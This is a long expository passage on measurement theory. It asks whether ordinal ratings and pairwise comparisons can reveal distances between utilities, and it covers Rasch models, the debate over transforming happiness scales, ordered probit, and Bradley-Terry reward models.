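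Linton and colleagues nevertheless think the fully general result has limited practical relevance, because estimating so many unknown functions takes very large samples when there are several covariates. Their method therefore restricts Λ to a family of curves with a few unknown parameters, such as the power functions. With ordinary sample sizes, researchers thus end up making assumptions about shape that the theory doesn't require.

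### Additive conjoint measurement

If F is common to all answers, its inverse turns each entry of the two-threshold table into a threshold minus a utility. Some increasing transformation therefore makes every entry the sum of a row effect and a column effect, and this structure doesn't depend on probability. Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when such a transformation exists and how far it determines the effects. Gérard Debreu introduced the theory in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964.

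Conjoint measurement theory overturned an old argument that psychology could never do better than ordinal scales. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) recounts that theorists had modelled measurement on weight, where the weights of two lumps of clay add up when we put them together. Nobody can combine two abilities or two preferences this way. Conjoint measurement needs only an ordered table in which changes in one factor can make up for changes in the other.

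Order alone can refute additivity, as it did for the recall rates Loftus invented to illustrate a cancellation condition. If the table passes all such tests, and a step in one factor can always be matched by a step in the other, the effects are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Utility then has an interval scale without any assumption about the form of F. This uniqueness is not guaranteed in a finite table. In the table where C got five stars with probability 0.82, for example, equal noise put C above 2 but did not determine how far above. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when finite tables do give a unique solution.

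The uniqueness also depends on the choice to combine utilities by adding them. Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists conventionally represent such structures with multiplication, as in mass times velocity for momentum. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and Luce and Narens regard the two representations as equally satisfactory. The utilities in an additive table are therefore cardinal only in the relative sense that Baccelli and Mongin describe.

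### Do Rasch models yield interval scales?

The statistician Georg Rasch proposed the best-known probabilistic model of this kind in 1960, for mental tests. In the Rasch model, the probability that a person passes an item is the logistic function of the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If we replace persons with answers and items with thresholds, we get the ordered-logit formula for the probability that an answer gets at least k stars. Whether Rasch models measure ability on an interval scale is therefore much the same question as whether ordinal regression measures distances between utilities.

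Perline and colleagues argued that Rasch models recover distances when they fit the data, because the Rasch model is additive conjoint measurement with random error. To illustrate this, they analysed two data sets in two ways. One analysis assumed the logistic form, and the other searched by computer for the increasing transformation that made the table most nearly additive. The first data set recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released convicts, such as whether they had finished school. The second came from an intelligence test that 1,094 Danish recruits had taken.

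| | Released convicts | Danish recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of person estimates | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Failures in the harder direction of the cancellation test | 24% | 11% |
| Departure from additivity after the best transformation ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |

The two analyses agreed almost perfectly for the convicts even though their data were far from additive, so agreement between the logistic form and a free search is poor evidence that a table is additive. The usual statistical tests gave conflicting results. An overall test suggested that the convicts' data fitted the Rasch model, if anything too well, but a test of whether each item's difficulty stayed the same across score groups failed for six of the nine items. The recruits' data are stronger evidence of additivity, but one in nine of their testable comparisons still violated cancellation, and Perline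 and colleagues had no way of judging how many violations chance alone would produce.

The most severe criticism came from the psychologist Joel Michell, who in 2000 called psychometrics a pathological science, arguing that it assumes without any serious test that psychological attributes are quantities, and then disguises the omission. He recommended conjoint measurement as the proper test. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) accept much of this criticism for classical test theory, which defines a person's true score in a way that no data could contradict. They reject it for models like Rasch's, because researchers routinely test these models and often find that they don't fit, and because the Rasch model is a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement.

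Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that no such test examines the quantity hypothesis on its own, because each also assumes that only one attribute affects the responses and that the response curve is logistic. They reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. This answers the charge of pathology, but it doesn't establish an interval scale. When a Rasch model fits, the probabilities are close to additive on the logistic scale. It doesn't follow that the attribute itself comes in equal units, since an exponentiated attribute with suitably unequal noise would have produced the same responses.

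Kyngdon later objected that measurement in the strict sense requires mapping observable relations into numbers, and that the Rasch model doesn't do this because it represents relations between probabilities, which nobody observes directly. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) replies that fitting the model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement but could in principle, depending on what counts as an empirical relation, which it treats as an unsettled philosophical question.

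Many who use Rasch models instead require the data to fit the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) holds that if a test doesn't fit, its designers should revise the test and keep the model. Persons and items that fit can then be located on an invariant interval scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same approach to evaluating language models, placing comments, questionnaire items and raters on one logistic scale. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire whose results don't depend on which items a person answers. It is weaker as evidence that the attribute is a quantity, because designers who drop the items that don't fit tend to end up with items that do.

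These models can recover distances between utilities only when the ratings contain error. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe the error-free case, named after Louis Guttman, in which anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. Such data put persons and items in order but don't show the distances between them. As the errors in a Rasch model shrink, every probability approaches 0 or 1 and the distances can no longer be recovered, although the attribute may be as quantitative as before. A perfectly consistent rater's answers therefore provide less information about gaps in utility than an erratic rater's do. The model measures how reliably a person's ratings separate two answers. It also measures how much more the person prefers one of them if a typical error corresponds to the same amount of utility everywhere on the scale.

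### When each person gives only a few responses

All of these arguments assume that the probabilities are known. Estimating them directly would require each person to rate the same answer dozens of times, but people seldom do this, and would remember their earlier ratings if they did. Perline and colleagues got around this by pooling people with the same total score, which is justified only if the Rasch model holds. Other researchers assume that each person's latent value is drawn from a population distribution, usually the normal. This assumption is separate from the choice of F and can also be wrong.

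Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, drop this assumption. They take yes-or-no questions with a known response curve and leave the distribution of people almost unrestricted. For any fixed number of questions, exact identification then fails for nearly all parameter values. For example, a slight change in the population's distribution can offset a slight change in one question's difficulty, leaving the predicted responses exactly the same. Identification still fails if we fix the population's mean, variance and any finite number of further moments.

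Cui and Xu also prove that the ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of questions. With many questions, researchers can therefore estimate both the questions' parameters and the shape of the population accurately, even though neither is exactly identified. The proof doesn't specify the constants in this rate, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether ten questions are enough. It also doesn't show that the ambiguity is small in surveys that ask each person for a single rating.

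## Can average ratings show which option is better?

Most people who use ratings fit no latent model at all. They average the stars and rank the options by the result. Suppose that one film gets only 4s, while half the viewers of another give it 3 and the other half give it 5. Both films average four stars. Assume that all viewers share the same thresholds and that their utilities can be added up, so that the better film is the one with the higher mean utility. If three, four and five stars stand for utilities v₃, v₄ and v₅, the first film's mean is v₄ and the second's is (v₃ + v₅)/2. The first film is better exactly when

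v₄ − v₃ > v₅ − v₄.

The two films' averages tie only because the numbers on the rating scale are evenly spaced. The second film is better if viewers reserve the fifth star for films they love, but the first is better if they give three stars to films they regret seeing.

The film with the higher average rating can still be the worse one. If every viewer gave the first film 4, while 60 per cent of the second film's viewers gave it 5 and the rest gave it 3, the second film would have the higher average, at 4.2. But it would be the worse film if the difference in value between three stars and four were more than one and a half times the difference between four and five.

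### Rankings that no relabelling can reverse

Some rankings hold however we space the stars. Let Δₖ be the gap in value between k stars and k + 1. A viewer who gives more than k stars adds that gap to the total, so the difference between the means of films 1 and 2 is

Σ Δₖ · [P₁(r > k) − P₂(r > k)].

Film 1 has first-order stochastic dominance over film 2 if it has at least as large a share of viewers above every threshold and a larger share above at least one. Its average is then higher whatever the sizes of the gaps between adjacent ratings, because every gap is positive. If film 1 leads at some thresholds and trails at others, large enough gaps where it trails put film 2 ahead. The film with only 4s leads by 50 percentage points at "more than three stars" and trails by 50 at "more than four", so neither film dominates.

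In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) extend this reasoning to regressions of ratings on variables such as income or age. They replace the rating with a series of yes-or-no variables (more than one star, more than two, and so on) and run a separate regression for each. Least squares is linear in the outcome, so the coefficient for any relabelled rating is Σ Δₖbₖ, where bₖ is the coefficient from the k-th yes-or-no regression. Relabelling can reverse the coefficient's sign if and only if two of the bₖ have opposite signs. Kaiser and Lepinteur prove this condition for regressions with several covariates and extend it to fixed effects and two-stage least squares.

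Kaiser and Vendrik apply the test to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people report more happiness than poorer people in the same country, but average happiness does not rise as the country grows richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, people called themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. For each unit rise in the logarithm of national income per head, the share who were not too happy fell by 0.025, but the share who were very happy fell by 0.054. The two coefficients are therefore 0.025 and −0.054. If the gaps between adjacent answers are equal, mean happiness falls as national income rises. Mean happiness rises instead if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy".

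Kaiser and Vendrik acknowledge that a ratio of 2.11 does not seem far-fetched. But even if the upper gap shrinks to zero, the positive effect is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). They conclude that we cannot reject the paradox for the United States under any relabelling.

### Bond and Lang's example

Relabelling gives everyone in a category the same value. But people who call themselves very happy may differ greatly in how happy they are, and these differences also affect mean happiness. Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, treat each category as an interval on a continuous latent scale and ask what the share of people in each category reveals about mean happiness. They begin with two invented groups.

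| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 55% | 55% |
| Pretty happy | 25% | 30% |
| Very happy | 20% | 15% |
| Mean if we number the categories 0, 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of the fitted normal distribution | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Mean of the fitted normal distribution | −0.18 | −0.14 |

Group A's answers dominate group B's, so A has the higher average under any numbering of the categories. To estimate latent happiness, Bond and Lang put the two thresholds at 0 and 1 for both groups and assume that happiness is normal within each group. For group A this gives two equations in two unknowns:

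Φ(−μ/σ) = 0.55 and Φ((1 − μ)/σ) = 0.80.

The standard normal distribution function Φ reaches 0.55 at 0.126 and 0.80 at 0.842. Subtracting gives 1/σ = 0.716, so σ is 1.40 and μ is −0.126 × 1.40, or −0.18. For group B, 0.85 replaces 0.80 and the mean is −0.14, so the group with the better answers has the lower estimated mean.

Both groups have 55 per cent of their members below zero, but A has more people above 1, so its curve must be wider. Because more than half of each group is below zero, a wider curve has a lower mean. In a more extreme case, the 45 per cent above zero are all very happy in A and all pretty happy in B. A normal curve can leave the interval from 0 to 1 empty only if its variance is infinite, so A's estimated mean falls without limit while B's stays near zero.

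Standard ordered probit avoids this result by assuming that both groups have the same standard deviation, and it then estimates that A's mean is 0.07 standard deviations higher. But if the groups differed only in their means, they would have different shares below both thresholds, and in this example the share below the lower threshold is the same in each group. With about 400 people in each group, a test would reject equal standard deviations.

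### The lognormal reversal

Allowing unequal spreads does not settle the ranking either, because we can still stretch the latent scale. Suppose that utility X is normal for both options and that option 1 has the higher mean and the lower variance. Replace X by exp(cX) for some positive c. This function is strictly increasing, so the predicted shares in every category stay the same if the thresholds move with the utilities. The new utilities have a lognormal distribution, with mean

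exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The variance now raises the mean. Option 2 comes out ahead when cμ₂ + c²σ₂²/2 is greater than cμ₁ + c²σ₁²/2. Dividing by c and rearranging gives

c > 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²).

In Bond and Lang's example, B has the higher mean and the lower variance, and the formula gives a c of about 0.10. This value bends the scale only very slightly, but it gives group A the higher mean again.

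If option 1 has both the higher mean and the higher variance, exp(cX) increases its lead. The transformation −exp(−cX) is also strictly increasing, but it stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top. Its mean is −exp(−cμ + c²σ²/2), which falls as the variance rises, so option 2 has the higher transformed mean once c exceeds 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₁² − σ₂²). One of the two transformations therefore reverses any ranking of normal means, unless the variances are equal.

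The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let S₁(x) and S₂(x) be the shares of people whose utility for each option is above x. After an increasing transformation h, the difference in means is

∫ h′(x) · [S₁(x) − S₂(x)] dx.

This is the earlier sum with a threshold at every point of the latent scale and the slope h′ in place of the gaps. If S₁ is never below S₂, the latent distribution of option 1 has first-order stochastic dominance over that of option 2, and option 1 has the higher mean under every increasing h. If the two curves cross, making h steep enough where the lower-ranked option has the higher curve reverses the ranking.

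Bond and Lang prove that two cumulative distributions with the same unbounded shape always cross if their spreads differ. Spreads estimated from large samples are practically never equal, so Bond and Lang conclude that ratings in a few categories can almost never rank two means without further assumptions about the distribution.

### Dominance of the answers and dominance of the utilities

In Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, one kind of dominance held without the other. Families in poor neighbourhoods could win a voucher to move to an area with little poverty. Among those who moved, 26 per cent later called themselves very happy and 17 per cent not too happy. In the comparison group, the shares were 24 and 29 per cent. The movers' answers dominate, so no relabelling that keeps the answers in order can give the movers a lower average.

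The fitted normal distributions still cross. The movers have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.63, against 0.44 and 0.79 for the comparison group. The distributions cross at 1.20, inside the "very happy" category, which starts at 1. Above that point, the comparison group has the larger share of people, and a c of 1.33 is enough to give that group the higher mean. Bond and Lang suggest that a few families may have been extremely happy in their old neighbourhood and never replaced what they had there.

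The reversal depends only on how happiness is distributed among people who gave the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when no relabelling can produce them. Bond and Lang would reply that the original ranking also makes an assumption about how happiness is distributed within each category. They use income as a comparison. Actors have a relatively high mean income although most earn little, so a survey with three income brackets could easily rank them below a profession with a lower mean.

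To draw conclusions about latent utility, Kaiser and Lepinteur add an assumption to the yes-or-no condition. Differences within categories must either run in the same direction as differences between categories or be weaker than them. The assumption fails if, for example, a treatment lifts a few people into a higher category but makes most others slightly less happy within theirs. The close agreement they found between whole-number and continuous measures of life satisfaction supports the assumption. But the slider used for a continuous measure also has a maximum, and people far above it would give the same rating as people who only just reach it.

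Two means can be ranked without assuming anything about what lies within each category, but the requirements are severe. With three categories, nobody in the happier group may choose the lowest category, nobody in the other group may choose the highest, and the happier group's share in the top category must be at least the other group's share in the middle one. On a five-star scale, one film must still dominate the other after every rating of the other is raised by a star, so the other film can have no 5s to begin with. A film with only 4s passes this test against a film with only 3s. Two films with a few thousand ratings each will almost always fail it, because both will have some ratings at each end of the scale.

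### The nine findings

In an empirical companion with the same title, Bond and Lang (2018) applied these tests to nine prominent findings about happiness. None met the strict requirements. They also rejected equal variances wherever they had the data to test them, so some lognormal transformation would change each result. The findings differ in how strong that transformation must be. For comparison, they used the skewed distributions of American income and wealth, whose means lie at the 74th and 80th percentiles, respectively. The table gives the value of c that reverses each of six findings. Positive values refer to exp(cX), and negative values to its mirror image.

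| Finding if happiness is normal | Reversing c | Skewness needed |
|---|---|---|
| Americans became less happy as national income rose | −0.68 | Much less than income |
| Moving with a housing voucher raised happiness | 1.33 | Less than income |
| Married people are more satisfied than the never-married | 0.32 for men, −2.69 for women | Less than income for men, far more than wealth for women |
| People living with children are less satisfied | −0.74 for men, −0.64 for women | About the same as wealth |
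| American women became less happy relative to men | −4.7 | Far more than wealth |
| People are less satisfied in years when they are disabled | 1.41 | Far more than wealth |

The other three findings are patterns, which change gradually. If life satisfaction is normally distributed, a percentage-point rise in unemployment appears to lower it 1.73 times as much as the same rise in inflation, but the two effects appear equal when c is 0.375. When c is 1.4, unemployment appears to raise mean satisfaction. In Denmark, satisfaction is roughly U-shaped over the life course under the normal distribution, but rises throughout under one transformation and falls throughout under the other. The pattern in France and Spain hardly changes. In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria moves from first place to last as the skew changes from right to left, while Iraq always stays in the bottom ten.

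These results vary more than one might expect from the general proof. Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disability lowers mean happiness on a wide range of scales. They also note that the lognormal family is narrow and that a transformation outside it might reverse a result with less skewness, so the required c is only a rough guide to how fragile a finding is.

### False alarms, misses and inversions

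In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, which use graded levels of agreement. All of those that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as measurements with equal units. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives the number of articles as 68.

Liddell and Kruschke ran conventional tests on simulated ratings, for which the true latent means are known. The tests produced false alarms (finding a difference where none exists), misses (finding no difference where one exists) and inversions (finding a difference in the wrong direction). The same errors affected interactions and trends. All three errors can occur even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. Suppose utilities are normally distributed and the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

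| Film | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Q | 4.0 | 2 | 3.67 |
| R | 4.2 | 2 | 3.79 |
| S | 4.6 | 2 | 4.02 |

Viewers like P and Q equally on average, but P has the higher average rating. They like R more than P, yet R's average rating is lower, and they like S much more than P, yet the two have nearly the same average rating. The scale stops at five stars, so the most enthusiastic viewers of the divisive films can't rate them high enough to offset the low ratings from disappointed viewers. Ratings from more viewers would make these averages more precise without correcting the error. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several questions doesn't help much either, probably because every question has the same ceiling.

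Such disagreements also occur with real ratings. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) compares average stars with ordered-probit estimates for 30 films and finds quite different rankings. Film 10 is well above film 26 in the ordered-probit model but below it by average stars. The slide deck *Ordinal Models* gives another pair where one film leads by 0.14 standard deviations in a conventional test but trails by 0.2 in an ordered probit. The slides call this pair cherry-picked and say that nobody knows how common such cases are.

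Ordered probit fits the 30 films' ratings much better than a model that treats stars as measurements, but the better fit alone doesn't justify the blog post's conclusion that we should watch film 10 first. If the two films' utilities have different spreads, a lognormal version with the opposite ranking fits exactly as well as the normal one. Good fit is a reason to prefer ordered probit to a model that predicts impossible ratings, such as 5.7 stars, but we can't use it to choose which latent scale to average on.

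Ordinal models can detect differences better than linear models. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments in which people rate computer-generated text. An ordinal model with 50 texts detected a true difference about as often as a linear model with 100. But they generated the ratings from an ordered-probit model, which gave the ordinal analysis an advantage it may not have with real raters.

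### Medians instead of means

One reply to Bond and Lang is to compare medians instead of means. An increasing transformation h keeps everyone in the same order, so the person in the middle stays there, and the median of h(u) is h applied to the median of u. The option with the higher median utility therefore still has the higher median after any such transformation. Kaiser and Lepinteur credit this reply to Chen and colleagues (2022) and to Bloem and Oswald (2022). Kaiser and Lepinteur still use the mean, because most economic and policy questions are about means.

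The median also ignores much of the information in the ratings. If 51 per cent of viewers give a film 4 and the rest give it 1, its median is 4, the same as if every viewer had given it 4. In the opening example, the divided film's median can be anywhere between three and five stars, and one extra viewer decides whether it beats its rival.

Coarse categories can also hide which group has the higher median. In Bond and Lang's invented groups, both medians fall in the lowest category, "not too happy", which contains 55 per cent of each group. The fitted distributions are normal, so their medians equal their means, −0.18 for A and −0.14 for B, and B's median stays higher under every increasing transformation. But the data do not show where in the lowest category either median lies, so B's lead depends on the assumed normal shape. If that assumption is wrong, the ranking of the medians may be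 wrong too.

Another way to avoid means is to compare the share of people in each category. Bond and Lang accept that this is enough if we care about the categories themselves, as a clinician might who wants fewer patients with severe depression. The housing vouchers reduced the share of people who were "not too happy", and this remains true under any transformation of the scale.

### Possible reversals and plausible ones

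Kaiser and Vendrik mainly reply that a reversal may be possible but implausible, because most reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. Kaiser and Vendrik argue from earlier experiments that people use it roughly evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur later estimated that plausible spacing between the points on the scale could reverse about a quarter of published results, compared with about 60 per cent if any spacing is allowed. Bond and Lang answer that it is no less reasonable to assume that happiness is distributed like income than to assume that it follows a normal distribution.

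The two sides judge plausibility by different standards, so a transformation can look mild to one and extreme to the other. Married men's lead in life satisfaction disappears at a c of 0.32, which produces a distribution much less skewed than that of incomes. The survey used a seven-point scale, with the first two thresholds at 0 and 1 and the men's mean a little above 5. Under exp(0.32X), moving from 5 to 6 on the latent scale counts about five times as much as moving from 0 to 1. If the thresholds were evenly spaced on the normally distributed latent scale, the reversal would require later points on the survey scale to count several times as much as earlier ones.

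Direct evidence that the thresholds are evenly spaced would therefore be strong evidence against this reversal. It would support the housing voucher result much less, because that survey had only two thresholds and the distributions cross above both. To defend that ranking, researchers would need evidence about how much happiness varies among people who all say they are very happy, such as how quickly they give that answer.

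## Do pairwise comparisons reveal the intensity that ratings leave open?

A person who picks the better of two answers doesn't assign stars, so we don't need to know the spacing of any thresholds. Comparisons may also be more precise than ratings. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) cites earlier work in which choosing between two items was more sensitive to subtle differences than scoring one item, and gave less variable responses. But one choice shows only which answer the person prefers. To learn how much they prefer it, we have to know how often they would make the same choice again. The information about intensity then comes from random error, as in ordinal regression.

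### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73.1 per cent of the time, or at odds of about 2.72 to 1, and chooses B over C at the same odds. If we assume that odds multiply along a chain, the odds of choosing A over C are 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 0.881.

If odds always multiply, we can take any option as a reference and let uᵢ be the logarithm of the odds of choosing i over it. The log odds of i over j are then uᵢ − uⱼ, so the probability of choosing i over j is

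P(i, j) = F(uᵢ − uⱼ), with F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

We can also derive the model from noise. On each occasion the person picks the option with the larger total, uᵢ + εᵢ or uⱼ + εⱼ. Option i wins when εⱼ − εᵢ is less than uᵢ − uⱼ, so F is the distribution of the difference between the two errors. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, with distribution function exp(−e⁻ˣ), their difference is logistic and we get the Bradley-Terry model. If the errors are normal, F is normal too, and we get Thurstone's 1927 model. Both have the same form as ordinal regression, with the other option's utility in place of the threshold.

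### One free constant for each prompt

As in ordinal regression, the zero point is arbitrary, so researchers usually set one utility, or the sum of all the utilities, to zero. One convention is enough only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through other options. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, we can add 5 to the utilities of A and B alone without changing how well the model fits the comparisons. Each connected set of options has its own free constant.

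This matters for reward models, which are trained on human feedback to give each AI response a numerical score. People usually compare two responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). We can therefore add any function of the prompt, c(x), to r(x, y) without changing any prediction. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about chemistry and 1 to a poem written for a different prompt, the comparisons provide no evidence that the chemistry answer is better. A trained network does have a particular c(x), but its architecture and training procedure determine which one.

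Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons a neural-network version of the Bradley-Terry model converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. For the constant to be the same across prompts, some comparisons have to link responses to different prompts. The paper recommends such comparisons for another reason. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators choose correctly more often. In the paper's example with normally distributed quality, annotators get 67.5 per cent of comparisons right, and 77.8 per cent if the spread of quality doubles.

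Getting more comparisons right is a gain in efficiency, which we could also achieve by collecting more data. But no number of comparisons within prompts could link the prompts, so linking them is a gain in identification. It is less clear, though, what people would be judging if we asked them to compare responses across prompts, such as whether a poem is better than an answer about chemistry.

### Noise as the unit of measurement

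The Bradley-Terry formula has no parameter for the size of the noise, because its logistic curve has a fixed width. If we write the size of the noise explicitly, the model becomes

P(i, j) = F((uᵢ − uⱼ)/s).

As in ordinal regression, setting the noise scale s to 1 makes the noise the unit of utility. A gap of 1 then means that the option with higher utility wins 73.1 per cent of the time. Ratios of gaps can still be identified if s is the same for all comparisons.

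If s differs between prompts, each prompt has its own zero and its own unit, so we can no longer compare gaps across prompts. Suppose an annotator can check answers to a factual question, so s is 0.5, but judges poems by mood, so s is 2. If the true gaps are 0.5 for the factual question and 2 for the poems, the better response wins 73.1 per cent of the time on both prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model puts both gaps at 1. With more comparisons, we could estimate the two win rates more precisely, but we still couldn't tell that one gap is four times the other.

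Without noise, comparisons give only an order, as ratings do. If A always beats B and B always beats C, utilities of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0) explain the choices equally well. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to such data, no finite utilities fit best, because widening the gaps always improves the fit.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove corresponding results for an agent that earns a reward at each step. A person compares sequences of steps by their total reward, with later rewards discounted. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and logistic noise of a known size, and they find that the answer depends on which sequences the person compares:

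- Comparisons between complete sequences identify all the totals up to one common constant.
- Comparisons between fragments identify the reward of every possible step exactly. Someone can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose total is zero, and this fixes the constant.
- Noiseless comparisons between fragments identify less. In some environments they determine the rewards up to a choice of unit. In others, the rewards could undergo any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero.

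Noiseless comparisons can sometimes reveal more than a bare order because the totals being compared are sums, and a ranking of sums limits the possible sizes of their parts. But Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons may not be enough to determine how the agent should best act when chance affects the outcome. The friend who had to choose between B and a coin toss using only the stars faced the same problem.

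They also caution that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the precise form of the noise. If an annotator makes a mistake in one comparison out of ten, however large the gap, every probability is 0.9 or 0.1, and these frequencies reveal only the order. Noise is informative about the size of the gap when mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, as they do with both normal and logistic noise.

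### Debreu's theorem

We do not have to assume a form for F if there are enough options. Gérard Debreu proved this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), two years before his work on additive conjoint measurement. His main conditions are:

1. P(A, B) and P(B, A) add up to 1.
2. If P(A, B) is at least P(C, D), then P(A, C) is at least P(B, D). This is the quadruple condition.
3. If one option beats A with a probability below q, and another beats A with a probability above q, then some option beats A with a probability of exactly q. This is solvability.

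Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, restate the theorem with an additional requirement that P(A, C) vary continuously with P(A, B) and P(B, C). They also assume that no probability is 0 or 1. There is then a utility function u such that

P(A, B) ≥ P(C, D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D),

and any other function with this property is a positive affine transformation of u.

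Simple algebra shows that the quadruple condition is necessary. If u(A) − u(B) is at least u(C) − u(D), adding u(B) − u(C) to both sides shows that u(A) − u(C) is at least u(B) − u(D). Solvability provides the options needed to measure utility gaps as Alt did, using choice frequencies instead of the person's judgements about which transitions are equal. An option that loses to A exactly as often as it beats C is halfway between them in utility, and Davidson and Marschak call it a stochastic midpoint. Once we know the utilities, we can plot the choice probabilities against the utility gaps and read off F.

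A finite set of options usually has no exact midpoints. Take three options with P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) ≥ P(B, C) ≥ ½. If u(A) is 1 and u(C) is 0, the theorem's inequality requires only that the gap from B to A be at least as large as the gap from C to B, so u(B) can be anywhere from 0 to ½. Knowing that P(A, B) and P(B, C) are 0.80 and 0.60 instead of 0.90 and 0.55 doesn't narrow this range unless we know F. More options add inequalities that narrow the range but generally don't reduce it to a point.

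There are exceptions. Davidson and Marschak point out that a set of options equally spaced in utility also has a unique scale. The example with two probabilities of 0.731 is such a case, because A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, so the two gaps are equal under every strictly increasing F.

### Stochastic transitivity

Davidson and Marschak tested the quadruple condition indirectly, by offering people bets in sets of three and checking two of its consequences. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires that A beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, violate both conditions, and no set of utilities can reproduce them.

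For three options, strong stochastic transitivity is enough to guarantee utilities whose differences match the order of the probabilities. For four it is not. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with four cars:

| Comparison | Probability that the first car wins |
|---|---|
| Car 1 against car 2 | 6/8 |
| Car 3 against car 4 | 5/8 |
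| Car 1 against car 3 | 7/8 |
| Car 2 against car 4 | 8/8 |

Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, so the quadruple condition requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but it does so less often. These choices could come from a buyer who always takes the more economical car if it goes at least ten kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some error. Car 2 goes at least that much further than car 4, so the buyer always takes it, but car 1 does not go that much further than car 3, so the buyer chooses between those two by comfort. The buyer is sensible, yet no F and no single utility for each car can produce these probabilities.

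Shah and colleagues report that strong stochastic transitivity has held in many experiments, while models with a specific F often fit badly. They quote Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), whose data "soundly rejected" every form of F they tried, although strong stochastic transitivity usually held. These results support a consistent order with less noise for larger differences. They support a utility scale less strongly, because the four cars also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

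Ryan (2018), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, constructs a case where probabilities depend on utilities but not on the differences between them. Let A, B, C and D have utilities 1, ⅞, ½ and 0, and suppose that the better of two options wins with probability

½ + ½ · uᵢ² · (uᵢ − uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the utility of the better one. This person discriminates more finely between good options than between poor ones. A beats B with probability 0.5625, and C beats D with the same probability, although the second gap is four times the first. Anyone who treated equal frequencies as equal gaps would be badly wrong. But other comparisons expose the mistake. The quadruple condition implies that A should beat C as often as B beats D, and the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.83.

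### Telling logistic noise from normal noise

If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.731, the logistic model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.881. Under the normal model, 0.731 corresponds to a gap of 0.616. Doubling this gap gives 1.232, so the normal model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.891. The two predictions differ by about one percentage point.

Suppose we knew the two probabilities of 0.731 exactly and wanted an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the logistic model at the 5 per cent level if the normal model were true. We would need about

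((1.96 × 0.324 + 0.84 × 0.312)/0.0102)² ≈ 7,700

comparisons of A with C, where 0.324 and 0.312 are the standard deviations of a single outcome under the two models. If we also had to estimate the other two probabilities, we would need about 15,000 comparisons of each pair, or 45,000 in total.

We need fewer comparisons when the options are further apart. If A beats B nine times out of ten, and B beats C equally often, the logistic model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.988, and the normal model predicts 0.995. If the first two probabilities are known, about 1,500 comparisons of A with C are enough to distinguish the models.

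More data do help here, because the two models make different predictions. But the models can imply similar gaps. In the first example, both imply that the two gaps are equal. If A beat B with probability 0.9 and B beat C with probability 0.6, the first gap would be 5.4 times the second under the logistic model and 5.1 times under the normal one. Choosing the wrong one of these two forms of F does less damage than a failure of their shared assumption that every pair has the same noise.

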